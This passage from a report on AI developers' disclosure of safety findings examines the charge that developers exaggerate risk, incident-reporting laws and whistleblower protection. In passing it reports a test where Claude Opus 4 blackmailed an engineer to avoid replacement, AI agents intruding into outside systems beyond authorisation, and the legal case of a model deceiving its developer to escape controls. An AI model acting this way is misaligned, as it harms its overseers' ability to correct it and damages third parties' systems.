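Developers have also published damaging findings that outsiders could not have discovered. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, described a test in which the model worked for a fictional company, learned that an engineer planned to replace it, and often tried to blackmail him. The result made headlines around the world.

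OpenAI's disclosures after the Hugging Face attack are harder to judge, because the victim had already made the attack public and a denial would have been risky. But OpenAI went further than the attack required. It began searching its agents' records back to November 2025, and had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents by October. Information Age reports that the search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day.

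A developer can also act on a finding instead of publishing it. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Giving up a release costs revenue, so this is good evidence that the test results influenced the company's decisions. It is weaker evidence of openness, because the news came out through a newspaper and an unreleased model doesn't normally get a system card.

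These cases show that developers don't hide everything unflattering. But the share of alarming findings they publish is unknown, because nobody outside the companies has a list of the findings. A developer might publish a dramatic result from an artificial test and withhold a less dramatic one that matters more to customers.

### The charge that developers exaggerate risk

Some critics think developers say too much about danger. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", eWeek reports. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Some also say that warnings work as advertising, because a model too dangerous to release must be very powerful.

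If the advertising charge is right, developers should be quick to announce alarming abilities and slow to admit that they lost control of a model. A model that can find thousands of flaws in software is dangerous in the wrong hands, but a security company would pay for it. A model that breaks into a government website while looking up health statistics is also dangerous, but that behavior wouldn't attract customers. Google's silence and OpenAI's delay fit this pattern. Anthropic's blackmail result and its prompt disclosure in July don't, unless the company thinks that being frank about such failures wins it customers.

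The strength of the charge about regulation depends on the rule. A rule that costs every developer $5 million a year would barely affect Google and might ruin a start-up, so a large company could gain by frightening politicians into adopting it. The Business Times notes that some young AI companies have warned of this effect. But Anthropic supported California's law on frontier AI, which places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million and spares most of Anthropic's smaller competitors. A licensing scheme with high fixed costs would fit the accusation better.

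A warning can be true even if the developer profits from it. The intrusions of 2026 happened, regardless of who gained from talk about them. But frequent dramatic warnings do not prove that a company is candid. Predicting that AI may one day threaten humanity gives regulators nothing to investigate and customers no immediate reason to cancel their contracts. Admitting that a particular model entered someone's system gives regulators an incident to investigate and customers a reason to leave. A company can therefore exaggerate distant risks while playing down recent incidents.

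### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The table gives the main duties of a large developer.

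| Law | What the developer must publish | Whom it must tell about a serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model | A state emergency office within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | A safety framework | A new state office within 72 hours |
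| EU code of practice | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

Publishing a model's report a month after release, as some developers did in 2025, would now violate SB 53 if the model is large enough to count as a frontier model. A developer may black out trade secrets, but it has to describe what kind of information it removed and explain why.

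SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. Developers generally have to report an incident only if it involves death, injury, or harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusions at Medicare and at the three companies that Gemini entered apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI and Google probably did not have to report them in California unless the models had deceived their developers in this way.

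The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act mainly regulates models on the EU market. It is less clear what a developer must tell the AI Office when an unreleased model enters an Australian website. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and a government taskforce is considering whether OpenAI broke it, but that prohibition doesn't require the intruder to report the intrusion. Australia is now considering compulsory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Kwon told the inquiry that his staff had been trying to devise a standard for actions that were voluntary.

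Reports to officials may also remain confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and from 2027 the state's emergency office will publish only an anonymised summary each year. This protects sensitive details and may encourage developers to write frankly, but a developer could also comply fully with the law without its customers learning about its incidents.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation equals roughly 16 minutes of sales. Canada's greenwashing law can cost a company 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Bad publicity probably worries a large AI developer more than the SB 53 fine does.

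Any deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, and so have more to report, than one that barely looks, which may make the careless company seem safer. OpenAI could have complied with such a rule most easily by never searching its 50 petabytes of records. A reporting duty therefore needs to be paired with a monitoring duty, but developers now largely decide for themselves how closely to monitor. They also decide which tests to run and whether to publish research on harms that fall short of a catastrophe, such as lost jobs.

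### Protection for employees who speak out

When a developer withholds a finding, its employees may be the only people who can reveal it. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had refused to sign, helped make it public.

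In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements over risk-related concerns, to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

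SB 53 grants part of this. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to act. It doesn't cover an engineer who finds an alarming result while working on a product, a safety researcher who goes to a newspaper, or an economist who thinks the company is suppressing research on unemployment.

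European protection is wider in some ways and narrower in others. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes to the press if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent, but only if there is a breach or reasonable grounds to believe there is one. The directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, such as staff at the testing company Irregular, who may learn of an incident before the developer does and whom SB 53 leaves out.
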